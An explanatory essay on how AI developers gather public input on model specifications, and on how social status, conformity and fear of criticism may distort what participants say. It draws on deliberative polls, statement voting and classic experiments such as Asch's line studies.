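# Status and self-censorship in public input on AI values

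## How the public is asked what AI systems should value

Several AI companies, universities and public bodies now ask ordinary people how AI models should behave. A public input process is any organised way of doing this. It can range from a survey in which people rank a chatbot's answers at home to an assembly that meets for more than a week. The results can change how a chatbot responds to everyone who uses it.

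Public consultations on what AI systems should value may not record people's views accurately. In any mixed group, people with more standing may talk more or persuade others more easily for that reason alone, and people with an unpopular or embarrassing opinion may keep it to themselves. Psychologists, political scientists and survey researchers have evidence on how large these effects are, though much of it concerns subjects other than AI. Using that evidence requires distinguishing who speaks, what people say aloud and what they answer in private, because a process can do well on one of these and badly on another.

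### Model specifications and why companies consult on them

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce replies. Most requests allow several reasonable replies, so the developer has to choose which kind to train the model to give. A model specification is a document stating how an AI model should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains a fairly small set of hard rules that no user can override, such as those against helping someone make a bomb, and a larger set of defaults, such as tone, that users can change by asking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

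OpenAI argues that it should ask the public about the rules for its models because even a more intelligent model could not simply work them out for itself, since questions of value often have no single correct answer on which everyone could agree. The company also wants legitimacy, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) lists as a key goal of its public surveys. *Collective Constitutional AI*, by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), responds to earlier research which found that the values language models express reflect only a limited slice of society. Putting the rules in writing makes consultation easier. Developers also train models on the choices of paid raters who compare answers, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and debate a list of principles far more readily than a large set of such choices.

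No expert can settle, for example, whether a chatbot should be allowed to act as a user's romantic partner, and some of the people who know most about the question would rather not discuss it with strangers.

### Four formats

The simplest format is private ranking. In OpenAI's 2025 survey, about 1,000 people in 19 countries read requests that the researchers had picked because the ideal reply was debatable. For each request, participants ranked four candidate replies, explained their ranking in writing, and scored and wrote criteria for a good reply. Each participant ranked replies to between five and twenty requests. Participants did not work in a group, so they had no audience of peers, but the researchers read everything and OpenAI later published the data.

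In statement voting, participants submit short statements and vote on those of others, without replying to one another. Huang and colleagues, working at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran such a vote with 1,002 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Individual votes are combined into totals, but other participants can read the statements. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, the organisers required people to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one of their own. This also gave people a fair idea, before they wrote, of what sort of opinion others had been willing to express.

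A Deliberative Poll adds discussion to a survey. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, devised the method in 1988. The organisers give a questionnaire to a random sample of the population. Those who agree to take part receive briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, the organisers assign participants to small groups at random, according to a Stanford flyer, and a moderator leads the discussion. Each group prepares questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in a session that everyone attends. Participants then answer the original questionnaire again. Group members do not see each other's questionnaire answers, though they hear what each person says in the discussion.

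In October 2023, Meta sponsored a Deliberative Poll on chatbots, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares these participants with 1,108 others who answered the same two questionnaires without any discussion in between. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India took part in another Deliberative Poll in November 2025, which involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. It covered AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on a user's behalf.

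According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in opinion on the second questionnaire "represent the conclusions the public would reach" with more information and engagement. That holds only if participants changed their minds because of what they learned and the arguments they heard. If some changed their answers because a confident speaker impressed them, or because they felt ashamed of their first answer, the change is much weaker evidence of what an informed public would think.

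In a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected residents hears testimony, discusses it over several days and usually works towards joint recommendations, so members make much of their contribution in front of one another. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes an assembly in which forty Americans met by video over eight days to discuss the governance of high-risk AI, not the wording of a model specification. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

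Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on another format, one-to-one interviews in which a language model asked the questions. These are closer to private ranking than to any discussion.

### Holding back, and what it is easily confused with

A reporter from Democracy Technologies, an online publication, watched one of the small groups in Meta's 2023 poll. The group was asked whether users who know they are dealing with an AI should be free to use it "in any way they like, including romantic relationships". The first speaker had no objection and mentioned the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. The next found the idea creepy but added that it might do less harm than prostitution. Several hands went up. In the rooms the reporter visited, some people kept their cameras off and contributed nothing, despite repeated prompts from the software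 running the session.

A hypothetical participant in that room packs orders in a warehouse, left school at sixteen, and has talked every evening for a year to a companion chatbot, a program built for continuing personal conversation. She thinks of it as her partner, and believes that it does her good and that companies should permit such relationships. The person who said "creepy" is, in this example, a university lecturer.

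Her private view, the one she would give if nobody could trace her answer, is that romantic roles should be allowed. Her stated view is whatever she says or writes where others can see. Self-censorship means withholding or altering a view one holds because of how others may react. She censors herself if she says nothing, or if she offers a weaker version of her view, such as that romantic roles might be acceptable for housebound people. If she says that she too finds them creepy, that is preference falsification, which means stating a view one does not hold because of social pressure. The distinction matters because silence only removes a voice from her side, while preference falsification also adds one to the opposing side.

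Status is the esteem and presumed competence that others grant a person, often based on gender, education, race or occupation. A lecturer on a citizen panel, for example, has higher status by education, though he might not by another measure. Status can affect the discussion even when nobody is afraid. The others may assume that he has thought harder about the matter than another member has, and that member may assume it too. Random selection does not prevent this, because it determines who takes part without changing their status. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute raises this objection to citizen panels in general, and describes the hope of removing power relations from democracy as attractive but implausible.

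Silence or a change of position can also have other causes. She might have been persuaded. The lecturer might point out that a company could raise the price of her companion or delete it overnight, and she might come to think that romantic roles are a bad idea. Her private view would then have changed along with her stated one, as the discussion's organisers intended. Or she might have had no opinion to hold back. In the German part of Meta's poll, the share answering "do not know" on the romance proposal fell from 13.3% to 4.6%, while support rose from 25.7% to 37.2% and opposition barely changed. The most likely explanation is that undecided people made up their minds, although totals like these cannot show how individual answers changed. If a companion user was never invited, her view is missing because of recruitment rather than self-censorship, and improving the discussion would not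 add it.

### From one person's view to a model's behaviour

The companion user's opinion has to pass through several stages before it reaches a chatbot. Rank and fear can affect most of these stages, in different ways.

A poll includes people who use AI companions only if they agree to take part. For the 2023 poll, YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 expressed interest. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 completed the process, about 9% of those first interviewed. Someone who thinks AI is a subject for educated people may decline, as may someone who does not want to discuss her companion use on a video call. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race, to match the sample to the population. This weighting cannot correct for a shortage of companion users within each age group or level of education. Other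 formats also exclude people through entry requirements. The OpenAI survey required participants to read English, and Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

To speak on Stanford's video platform, participants press a button to join a queue and then have up to 45 seconds. Fear of criticism has its most direct effect when a participant has heard the word "creepy" and is deciding whether to press the button.

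Even if she speaks, the group may pass over her remark and return to the lecturer's. The groups choose what to ask the experts, so if nobody takes up her point that companionship has helped her, no expert will address the evidence for it, and participants in every other room will miss that answer too.

The platform transcribes the discussion as it happens, and administrators can see the transcript and how long each person has spoken. If a participant stays silent, the transcript contains nothing of her view. She can still give it in the final questionnaire, which the group doesn't see. Her answers there are not strictly private, though, because the researchers compare the same people before and after the discussion, so somebody must be able to link her two sets of answers. If she doubts that the link is secure, she may be careful in the questionnaire too.

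Summarising comes next, and the methods vary a great deal. Meta receives the survey results together with the main themes of the small-group discussions. When a language model does the summarising there is a further hazard: *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that such models may override minority perspectives because of their own biases. In statement voting the summary is partly arithmetic. Moderators in the Anthropic exercise removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and unintelligible statements and reworded others, which left 275. The researchers then scored each statement s by what they call group-aware consensus. Software had sorted the voters into two clusters, A and B, according to their voting patterns, and the score was the estimated chance of agreement in one cluster multiplied by the chance in the other:

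GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one. If the two clusters agree equally often, a statement needs about 85% support in each to be included. A statement in favour of romantic roles with 90% support in one cluster and 40% in the other would score 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4) and be excluded. A rule that requires broad agreement can exclude a minority view even when everyone votes honestly, and it would be a mistake to count such a loss as self-censorship.

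In the last stage, adoption, the company's status matters most because it decides how to use the public's input. At OpenAI, a researcher or a language model turned the survey answers into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Staff then weighed these against safety policy and product plans, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. Huang and colleagues went straight to fine-tuning an experimental model on the public's principles. Democracy Technologies noted that Meta had not committed in advance to any particular follow-up to the 2023 poll.

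### What the organisers count

How much self-censorship distorts the result depends on which of these records the organisers use. In an invented group of ten, four people privately think romantic roles are acceptable and six do not. Two of the four say nothing, and a third, the companion user, says she finds the idea creepy. The transcript then shows one speaker in favour and seven against, or 12.5% support among those who spoke. If nobody has changed their mind, the final questionnaires still show four in ten in favour.

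A process that counts only final private answers therefore protects her vote but not her influence on the others. The six opponents never heard her reasons, and the one person who did defend romantic roles may lose confidence after listening to seven objections and switch sides. The questionnaires would then correctly show that three people in ten hold the view, but the group might have reached a different result if all four supporters had spoken. Private ranking avoids this problem by having no discussion, so nobody learns from anyone else's experience.

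People may also censor themselves when they explain their rankings in writing. The companion user might rank the replies honestly but write that adults should be free to choose, because that sounds better than saying that she loves a chatbot. This matters when organisers rely on the written reasons, as OpenAI did when it used a language model to judge whether participants' explanations supported the intent behind a proposed change. A drafter who took her explanation at face value might write a rule about personal freedom and never consider whether a sudden change to the product would hurt people who depend on it.

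## Why rank and fear of criticism change what people say

The companion user might keep quiet because she assumes that the lecturer knows better, or because she fears what the group would think of her. If she defers to him, she may really change her mind, and then her answer in a secret ballot will change too. If she is only afraid, she will still give her original view in a secret ballot. Sociologists have mostly studied deference, while pollsters and economists have mostly studied fear, and their theories imply different remedies.

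### Status and expected competence

By the 1960s, researchers had repeatedly found that people's rank outside a discussion predicted their influence in it. During ward rounds at a psychiatric hospital, the most passive resident doctor participated more than the most assertive nurse. In bomber crews, pilots influenced decisions more than navigators, and navigators more than gunners, even when the pilot was wrong and the task had nothing to do with flying. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971), in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, collected such findings and proposed a single explanation, now known as status characteristics theory.

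The theory starts with a trait that people can see or learn about, such as education. The trait matters if people value one version of it more than the other, associate particular skills with each version, and draw a general conclusion from it, for instance that graduates are clever. When group members who differ on such a trait have a problem to solve together, they need some idea of who will be good at solving it, and they use the trait if they have nothing better to go on.

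People expect someone of higher status to be better at a task even when nobody has connected that status with the task. Berger and colleagues call this the burden of proof, meaning that status counts unless people already believe it is irrelevant. Most people believe that professors are no better than students at basketball, so a professor gets no deference on the court. Few people have a settled view on who is good at deciding how a chatbot should behave, so they may assume that a lecturer is.

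Because of that assumption, other members ask the lecturer for his opinion more often, he volunteers more suggestions, the group receives them more warmly, and people he disagrees with are more likely to give way. The companion user forms the same expectations about herself, so she may be among those who ask for his opinion. This can happen without anyone being rude or domineering.

Berger and colleagues describe a test on 180 Air Force staff sergeants. Each sergeant believed that his partner, whom he could not see, was either a captain or an airman third class from a distant unit. The pair judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, with the areas too close for the answer to be obvious. Each man chose, saw what he took to be his partner's choice, and then made a final choice on his own. Sergeants who knew only their partner's rank stuck with their own choice 81% of the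 time with an airman and 75% with a captain. The gap grew to 88% with an airman and 74% with a captain when the experimenters added that the higher-ranking man had scored better on an army test and that such scores predicted success at the task.

A gap of six percentage points is modest, but the sergeants could not see the captain, he could not give them orders, and rank was irrelevant to the task. They also had little reason to fear his reaction, since they made their final choices separately. They changed their answers because they thought he was more likely to be right.

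The theory covers groups whose members believe that some answers are better than others and that it is proper to learn from one another. A Deliberative Poll encourages both beliefs. The theory makes no prediction about participants who regard romance with a chatbot as a matter of taste. Berger and colleagues also report that status differences matter less when people know they are equal in another respect, such as age. Someone who ranks high on one trait and low on another has an intermediate amount of influence, so the effect of education in a real group depends on who else is in the group.

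### The spiral of silence

For months before the 1965 West German election, the two main parties stayed level in voting intentions, while expectations about who would win moved steadily. In the final days, 3 to 4% of voters shifted towards the expected winner, according to Montgomery College's *Spiral of Silence*. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who co-founded a German polling organisation, published her explanation in 1974, the spiral of silence: people who think their view is losing support speak less, which makes it look weaker and silences more people.

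*Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks* (Eilders, Gerads and colleagues, 2022) describes how fear of isolation affects what people say. People watch the mass media and those around them to estimate how many others share their view, and this estimate is called the perceived opinion climate. They speak freely if they think they are in the majority, but fall silent or disguise their opinion if they think they are in the minority. Everyone else then hears a more one-sided range of opinions, which leads a few more people to conclude that they are outnumbered.

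Critics of Noelle-Neumann doubt that everyone fears isolation equally, and that people have the "quasi-statistical sense" she thought they used to gauge opinion across a country. They also say she paid too little attention to friends and family. Gauging opinion is hard in a small group too, because people have to judge from the first few voices. In a group of ten with four supporters of romantic chatbots and six opponents, all equally ready to speak, the first two speakers will both be opponents in a third of cases (6/10 × 5/9) and both be supporters in only 13% (4/10 × 3/9). Chance alone therefore makes a discouraging start more likely for the minority than for the majority.

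Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019), in *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism*, point out that spiral of silence theory makes two predictions. At any given time, people who feel outnumbered should speak less than others. That gap should also widen as they respond to one another's silence; otherwise there is no spiral. Most studies have tested only the first prediction and found a small effect. Their results can also be misleading, because a view that is losing ground may still be voiced more often than its rival on the day of the survey.

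### How silence distorts a count

Suppose that in a population of 100 people, 40 privately hold view A and 60 hold view B. If A-holders speak with probability 0.6 and B-holders with probability 0.9, then on average 24 people speak for A and 54 for B, so A appears to have 31% support (24 of 78 voices). If that discourages A-holders and their probability of speaking drops to 0.5, A's apparent support falls to 27% (20 of 74 voices), even though nobody has changed their mind.

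The size of the error depends only on how the two speaking rates compare:

apparent odds of A = true odds of A × (A-holders' speaking rate ÷ B-holders' speaking rate)

Here the true odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by the ratio of the rates at which the two sides speak up, 0.6/0.9, gives odds of 24 to 54, or 0.44, among those who speak. If half of each side spoke up, fewer people would be heard, but the odds would still be 0.67.

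A spiral can stop short of complete silence. When the A-holders' speaking rate fell from 0.6 to 0.5, it dropped about 11 percentage points for every 10 points by which A seemed weaker than its true 40%. If they keep reacting that strongly, A drops to 25% of the voices in the next round and levels off at about 24%. If they instead cut their rate by 25 points for every 10, nobody speaks for A by the fourth round. Evidence for the theory must therefore show how strongly people react, not just that they react.

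Weighting a sample to match the population, as in Meta's poll, corrects the count when silence depends only on education. Suppose that half of the 100 people have degrees, and that 10 graduates and 30 non-graduates favour A. Graduates speak with probability 0.9 and non-graduates with probability 0.6, whatever their view. Of the 75 people who speak, 27 favour A, or 36%. But A has the support of 20% of the graduates who speak and 60% of the non-graduates who speak, so giving the two groups equal weight produces the correct figure of 40%.

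Weighting fails when people's willingness to speak depends on the view they hold. Suppose now that 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates hold A, and that A-holders speak with probability 0.6 and B-holders with 0.9, as in the original example. In each group, 12 people speak for A and 27 for B. Graduates make up half of those who speak, matching their share of the population, so the sample looks representative, weighting changes nothing, and A stays at 31%. Weighting more finely by age or gender would not help unless A-holders and B-holders within each category were equally willing to speak. To fix the count, organisers need private answers or some other estimate of how much more readily B-holders speak.

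### Saying what one does not believe

So far, the people who hold view A but don't voice it have only stayed silent. If 4 of the 16 who stayed silent in the first round had said they supported B instead, A would have had 24 of 82 voices, or 29%. Timur Kuran, an economist at Duke University, coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting a view other than one's own in this way.

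In 1995 Kuran published an article called *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*. A small example shows why hidden opinion might produce surprises. Ten people privately support a proposal, but each will admit it only after a certain number of others have done so. Two need one other person to go first, and the other eight need two, three, four and so on up to nine, respectively. Since everyone is waiting for someone else, nobody speaks. If one of the two who need only one person speaks anyway, the other follows, which is enough for the person who needs two, and soon all ten have declared their support. Visible support has gone from none to all with hardly any change in private opinion.

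People may also misjudge what those around them privately think. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* describes a staff meeting in which several people have reservations about an initiative but say nothing, each taking the others' silence as agreement. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group privately reject a norm but wrongly believe the others accept it. It can make a majority view look like a minority one. If 60 people hold view A and each speaks with probability 0.4, while 40 hold view B and each speaks with probability 0.9, then on average 24 people speak for A and 36 for B, so A appears to have only 40% support.

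The spiral of silence can occur without that mistake, because people in a real minority may estimate its size correctly and still prefer to keep quiet. An accurate poll would encourage the hidden majority to speak but would only confirm to the real minority that it is outnumbered.

### What a remark reveals about the speaker

The economist Glenn Loury argues in his 1994 essay *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* that listeners have a sensible reason to think badly of a person for holding certain opinions. They usually cannot check a speaker's motives, and someone with bad motives may be trying to manipulate them. So besides asking whether an argument is sound, they ask, "What type of person would say such a thing?"

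In the 1980s, some lifelong opponents of apartheid thought trade sanctions would hurt black South Africans more than help them. The South African government was the most visible advocate of that argument. According to Loury, few American college administrators openly questioned the campaign to sell shares in companies operating in South Africa, because their students would have seen them as obstructionists.

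In Loury's explanation, people who share a community's values tend to care most about remaining in good standing, and the community shuns those who say offensive things. Loyal members with an awkward opinion therefore have more to lose by voicing it than people who reject the community's values. So anyone who does voice it is more likely than average to be disloyal, and listeners are right to be suspicious.

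The suspicion also grows as people stay silent to avoid it. Suppose that 20 members of a large panel think chatbots should be allowed to play romantic partners. Fifteen of them care about protecting users, and the other five want no limits on chatbots at all, even for children. If all 20 speak, a listener who hears one of them defend romantic roles should think there is a one in four chance that the speaker opposes all limits. If ten of the fifteen decide not to risk speaking, the chance rises to one in two. If only one of the fifteen still speaks, it is five in six. Loury compares this to people hoarding good coins and spending bad ones. Moderates keep their opinions to themselves, so public debate can be more polarised than private opinion.

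Loury's speaker holds back to stay in favour, but Morris (2001) showed in *Political Correctness* that a speaker who cares only about good decisions may hold back too. In his model, an adviser and a decision maker want the same thing. The right decision depends on whether a fact is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. The adviser receives a hint that is correct with probability γ, which is greater than one half but less than one, and then reports 0 or 1. The decision maker thinks the adviser is honest with probability λ and otherwise biased, wanting the action that suits 1 whatever the facts. After the decision, the truth comes out, and they repeat the process once with a new question.

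In the second round she has no future to protect, so an honest adviser reports her hint and a biased one always reports 1. A report of 0 must come from an honest adviser, so the decision maker believes it as far as the hint allows. After a report of 1, he puts the probability that the fact really is 1 at

(1 − λ + λγ) ÷ (2 − λ)

Suppose an adviser gets hints that are right 80% of the time. If the decision-maker is 90% sure she is honest, he puts the probability that her advice is right at 0.75. If he is only 50% sure, he puts it at 0.60, not far above the 0.50 he started with. An honest adviser therefore has a practical reason to care about her reputation, because she can't help him much later on if he doubts her honesty.

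That gives her a motive to lie in the first round. In any outcome where her reports carry information, biased advisers say 1 more often than honest ones do, so saying 1 damages her reputation even if it turns out to be true, and saying 0 improves it even if it turns out to be false. If she cares enough about the second decision, she will say 0 after a hint of 1. The decision maker can work this out, so he no longer learns much from a 0. Morris proved that if an honest adviser cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information, although both she and the decision maker would be better off if she did.

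Suppose the companion user also has something useful to say about a later proposal, such as whether chatbots should remember past conversations. If she defends romantic roles first, the group may discount everything she says afterwards. Even if she isn't timid and doesn't want anyone's approval, she could keep quiet about romance so that the group will listen to her about memory.

Morris's result concerns one adviser with a bias in a known direction, and he does not consider several informed people speaking, as they do on a panel. He also found that judging people by what they say has benefits, since it makes biased advisers more careful and helps listeners identify them. *Self censorship for democrats* goes further and argues that democracies have reasons to tolerate self-censorship as an "ordinary vice". Tact may make a discussion more pleasant, but organisers who want to know what people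 think lose information whether people held back out of tact or fear. Loury observes in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason* that apparent agreement under these conditions is no longer good evidence of anything.

### Whose way of arguing counts

Some political theorists object to the rules of discussion themselves. Lynn Sanders (1997) argued that the citizens who are better at putting their case in calm, general terms are usually those who already have advantages, though she conceded that opposing deliberation "seems irrational", since it promises to settle disputes by exchanging reasons. Nancy Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, criticised the idea that people can set aside their differences in status and talk as if they were equals. She argued that the manners expected in public debate were themselves marks of status, so people who lacked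 them stood out. Iris Marion Young likewise argued that norms of formal and general speech favour some speakers while seeming neutral.

On this view, the companion user may be at a disadvantage even if she speaks up and nobody looks down on her. The lecturer says that society must weigh autonomy against dependence, while she says that after a night shift she has nobody else to talk to. Both have given a reason, but a moderator or summariser who is looking for arguments will write down his, because hers sounds like an anecdote.

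Defenders of deliberation have accepted much of this. Jane Mansbridge, in an essay in *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique*, credits Fraser with ideas now established among theorists of deliberation, including paying attention to inequality and allowing self-interest as long as it respects fairness and other people's rights. Many of these theorists also accept testimony and personal stories as reasons, and a recent version of a common scheme for scoring the quality of discussion counts a story as a justification. Organisers can invite such stories by asking participants what has happened to them as well as what they think.

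This is a good answer to the complaint about style, but it makes the problem of fear worse. The lecturer can defend romantic roles in the abstract without revealing his private life, but if the companion user can contribute only by telling her own story, she has to disclose what she would rather hide. A process meant to gather testimony about embarrassing subjects therefore needs a way for people to give it without the group knowing whose it is.

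### Predictions that can be tested

The theories overlap a great deal, since each predicts that some people will speak less than others. Their predictions differ when an organiser changes only one feature of the discussion.

| Change | Status characteristics theory | Spiral of silence | Loury and Morris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide education and occupation, keep names | Less-educated members speak more and defer less | No direct effect | No direct effect |
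| Hide names, show occupations | Deference to high-ranking occupations continues | People with unpopular views speak more | People with suspect views speak more |
| Publish an accurate private poll first | No direct effect | People who had underestimated their support speak more | Suspect views stay rare, even if many hold them privately |
| Ask for a private answer at the end | Answers stay closer to those of high-status members | Silent members give their own view | Silent members give their own view |

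Morris's model also implies that people should be franker at the end of a process, when they have no more decisions to influence. Loury's model implies that the few who voice a suspect view should be more extreme than those who hold it privately. In Kuran's account, apparent agreement can last for a long time and then reverse quickly, whereas in a spiral of silence the weaker side gradually loses ground. Sanders, Fraser and Young would expect a gap to remain even if organisers hid everyone's rank and name, because an educated person's way of speaking would still carry more weight.

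People who privately move towards the lecturer's position may have found his argument convincing, so the change doesn't prove that they deferred to him. To isolate the effect of status, a researcher has to keep the words the same and change only the rank of the person who appears to say them.

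## Controlled experiments on status and conformity in groups

An experimenter can also remove the arguments altogether, as the psychologist Solomon Asch did in the 1950s. He put people in groups that contradicted them without giving reasons, on questions with obvious answers. Later experimenters brought the arguments back and varied who was in the group, how it reached decisions and whether others would learn a member's answer.

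### One person against a unanimous group

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) tested 123 male American students, one at a time, in groups that usually had seven to nine other members. The experimenter showed them a line and asked which of three others had the same length. Everyone answered aloud in turn, with the student being tested next to last. The others were all working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was off by at least three-quarters of an inch. Students who faced the group made errors 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students who judged the lines individually and in writing.

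Nearly two-thirds of the answers were therefore correct. Twenty-nine students never followed the group, and six followed it every time. Textbooks tend to stress the conformity. Of 20 textbooks in a review reported by *The Psychologist*, 14 gave the share of answers that followed the group, and only one gave the larger share that did not. None mentioned that 95% of the students defied the group at least once.

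Asch interviewed the students who gave way and found that their reasons differed. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes some who quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the group was copying its first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway. A third set took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they had to hide. Students therefore conformed out of both deference and fear, even though nobody in the room had higher status than anyone else.

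To test how much depended on answering aloud, Asch arranged for 14 more students to arrive late. The experimenter told them they could no longer join in aloud but could write down their answers as the others spoke. Their error rate was 12.5%. Taken at face value, this result means that letting students write their answers instead of saying them in front of the group removed about two-thirds of the group's effect.

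That is a rough measure of the gap between stated and private views, and Asch said his sample was too small to establish the difference statistically. A latecomer may also feel less bound to a group he has not fully joined. The written answers were not fully private, since 13 of the 14 participants assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the group's. The remaining errors could reflect real doubt about the lines, or embarrassment in front of the experimenter.

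### What one ally does

Having a single companion who disagreed with the majority reduced subjects' errors even more than answering in writing did. When the companion gave correct answers, subjects made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group. In one version, the companion chose a line that was even further from the correct answer than the majority's, and subjects' errors still fell to 9%.

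The size of the majority mattered much less than whether it was unanimous. One opponent had little effect. Subjects erred 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, and adding more changed little. When a partner who had sided with the subject joined the majority after six rounds, the subject conformed about as much as if he had never had a partner. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less, so some of the effect of his support lasted after he left.

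In a small group discussing romantic chatbots, someone who uses a companion chatbot might find it easier to speak once anyone breaks the group's agreement that such relationships are creepy. Random assignment often leaves people without a potential ally. If one person in ten holds a view and the organisers form groups of ten at random, someone who holds it has a 39% chance of being the only one in their group who does (0.9 to the power of nine). If one in five holds the view, the chance is 13%.

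However, an ally with more extreme views could harm a dissenter as well as help. Misjudging a line is unlikely to make others suspect bad character, but defending a controversial use of AI might. If a participant who opposes all limits on chatbots defends letting them play romantic roles, Loury's argument implies that listeners may think worse of the next person who does the same.

Asch also tripled the number of critical rounds for 19 students, to see whether they would tire of resisting. The error rate stayed about the same, and nobody who had held out for the first eight rounds gave way later. People seemed to commit early and stay consistent. If that holds for discussions, the first few minutes matter more than how long the discussion lasts.

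### From lines to political opinions

Similar results have since been found outside 1950s America. In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 202 usable subjects, most of them women, and five accomplices in each group. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they offered a Swiss franc for each correct answer. They cite an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications by other researchers.

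Paying people for accuracy does not always reduce conformity. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, 90 people identified suspects alongside two of the experimenters' accomplices, who gave wrong answers. A reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This would make sense if people who badly want to be right but cannot tell what is right pay more attention to others' answers. Questions about how a chatbot should behave are closer to the hard task, so urging participants to take them seriously could make them more deferential.

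Once they had judged the lines, the Bern students answered five political questions aloud, again after hearing four accomplices all give the same answer. The researchers chose that answer at random.

| Should this group have more power or freedom? | Students saying yes after the group said yes | Students saying yes after the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
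| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average difference is 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this strikingly close to the error rate for lines. But that rate compares answers under pressure with the truth, while the 38 points compare students pushed towards yes with students pushed towards no. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19% of the students away from what they would have said alone. That is still enough to turn a minority into a majority on a close question.

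The private questionnaire that followed measured personality and did not repeat the political questions, so the experiment does not show whether the students changed their minds or only their answers. An older study by Richard Crutchfield helps somewhat because his subjects answered anonymously. Of those who judged alone, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who believed that others agreed. The two conditions had 40 and 50 people, so the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that hiding people's names does not stop a visible majority from influencing them.

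### Who talks in a jury

The members of Asch's groups were equal in rank and could not discuss anything. In the same decade, Fred Strodtbeck and others at the Chicago Jury Project studied groups whose members differed in rank and talked freely. They drew people from the jury rolls and had them deliberate on mock trials. According to Cornwell and Hans's summary in *Representation through Participation* (2011), the people who participated most tended to be upper-class men with high-status occupations. Groups also disproportionately chose men and people of higher occupational status as leaders. Leaders speak more than other jurors and seem more influential, so letting a group choose its own leader can enlarge a small initial status advantage.

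The effect depends on the setting. *Jury Research in America* reports that early mock juries on a civil case reproduced the usual relations between men and women, but that findings from a criminal case conflicted. In a dissertation on jurors, Dow concluded that some findings about small groups do not apply to juries, perhaps because everyone enters the jury room as a presumed equal. Cornwell and Hans analysed questionnaires from 2,189 jurors who had served on 302 criminal juries in four American courts. Status still shaped how much jurors took part, though the patterns for race and sex differed in some respects from those in earlier research.

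People can also stay quiet because someone else has already made their point. In earlier mock juries, members of a large faction each spoke less than members of a small one, and Cornwell and Hans suggest that high-status jurors may speak for their faction. In the chatbot discussion, the companion user might stay quiet because a well-educated supporter of romantic roles has already argued for them, and the group would not hear about her experience.

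These studies can't fully separate status from whatever comes with it, because researchers can't assign occupations at random. A company director may talk more because of his rank, because he has practice at meetings, or because he understands the accounts that the case is about. Researchers can, however, randomly assign the other people in a participant's group.

### Numbers of women and decision rules

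In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) studied 470 people in 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group from none to five and rolled dice to decide whether the group needed majority or unanimous agreement. The participants were students and other residents of two American towns. All were white and non-Hispanic, because adding racial differences would have required many more groups.

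Each group had to choose a principle for sharing money that its members would later earn from a task, such as letting everyone keep their own earnings, guaranteeing a minimum or dividing the total equally. The researchers asked for the most just principle, one that could also apply to society at large. The discussions had no moderator and lasted 25 minutes on average. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure how long they spoke. The groups then voted by secret ballot.

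In a group of five, each person would do 20% of the talking if all participated equally. The table gives the average share for an individual woman and an individual man.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: woman | Majority rule: man | Unanimous rule: woman | Unanimous rule: man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
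| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60% as much as the average man in her group, and the gap disappeared only when women outnumbered men four to one. Under unanimous rule, women did better when there were few of them, and a lone man among four women took 29% of the speaking time.

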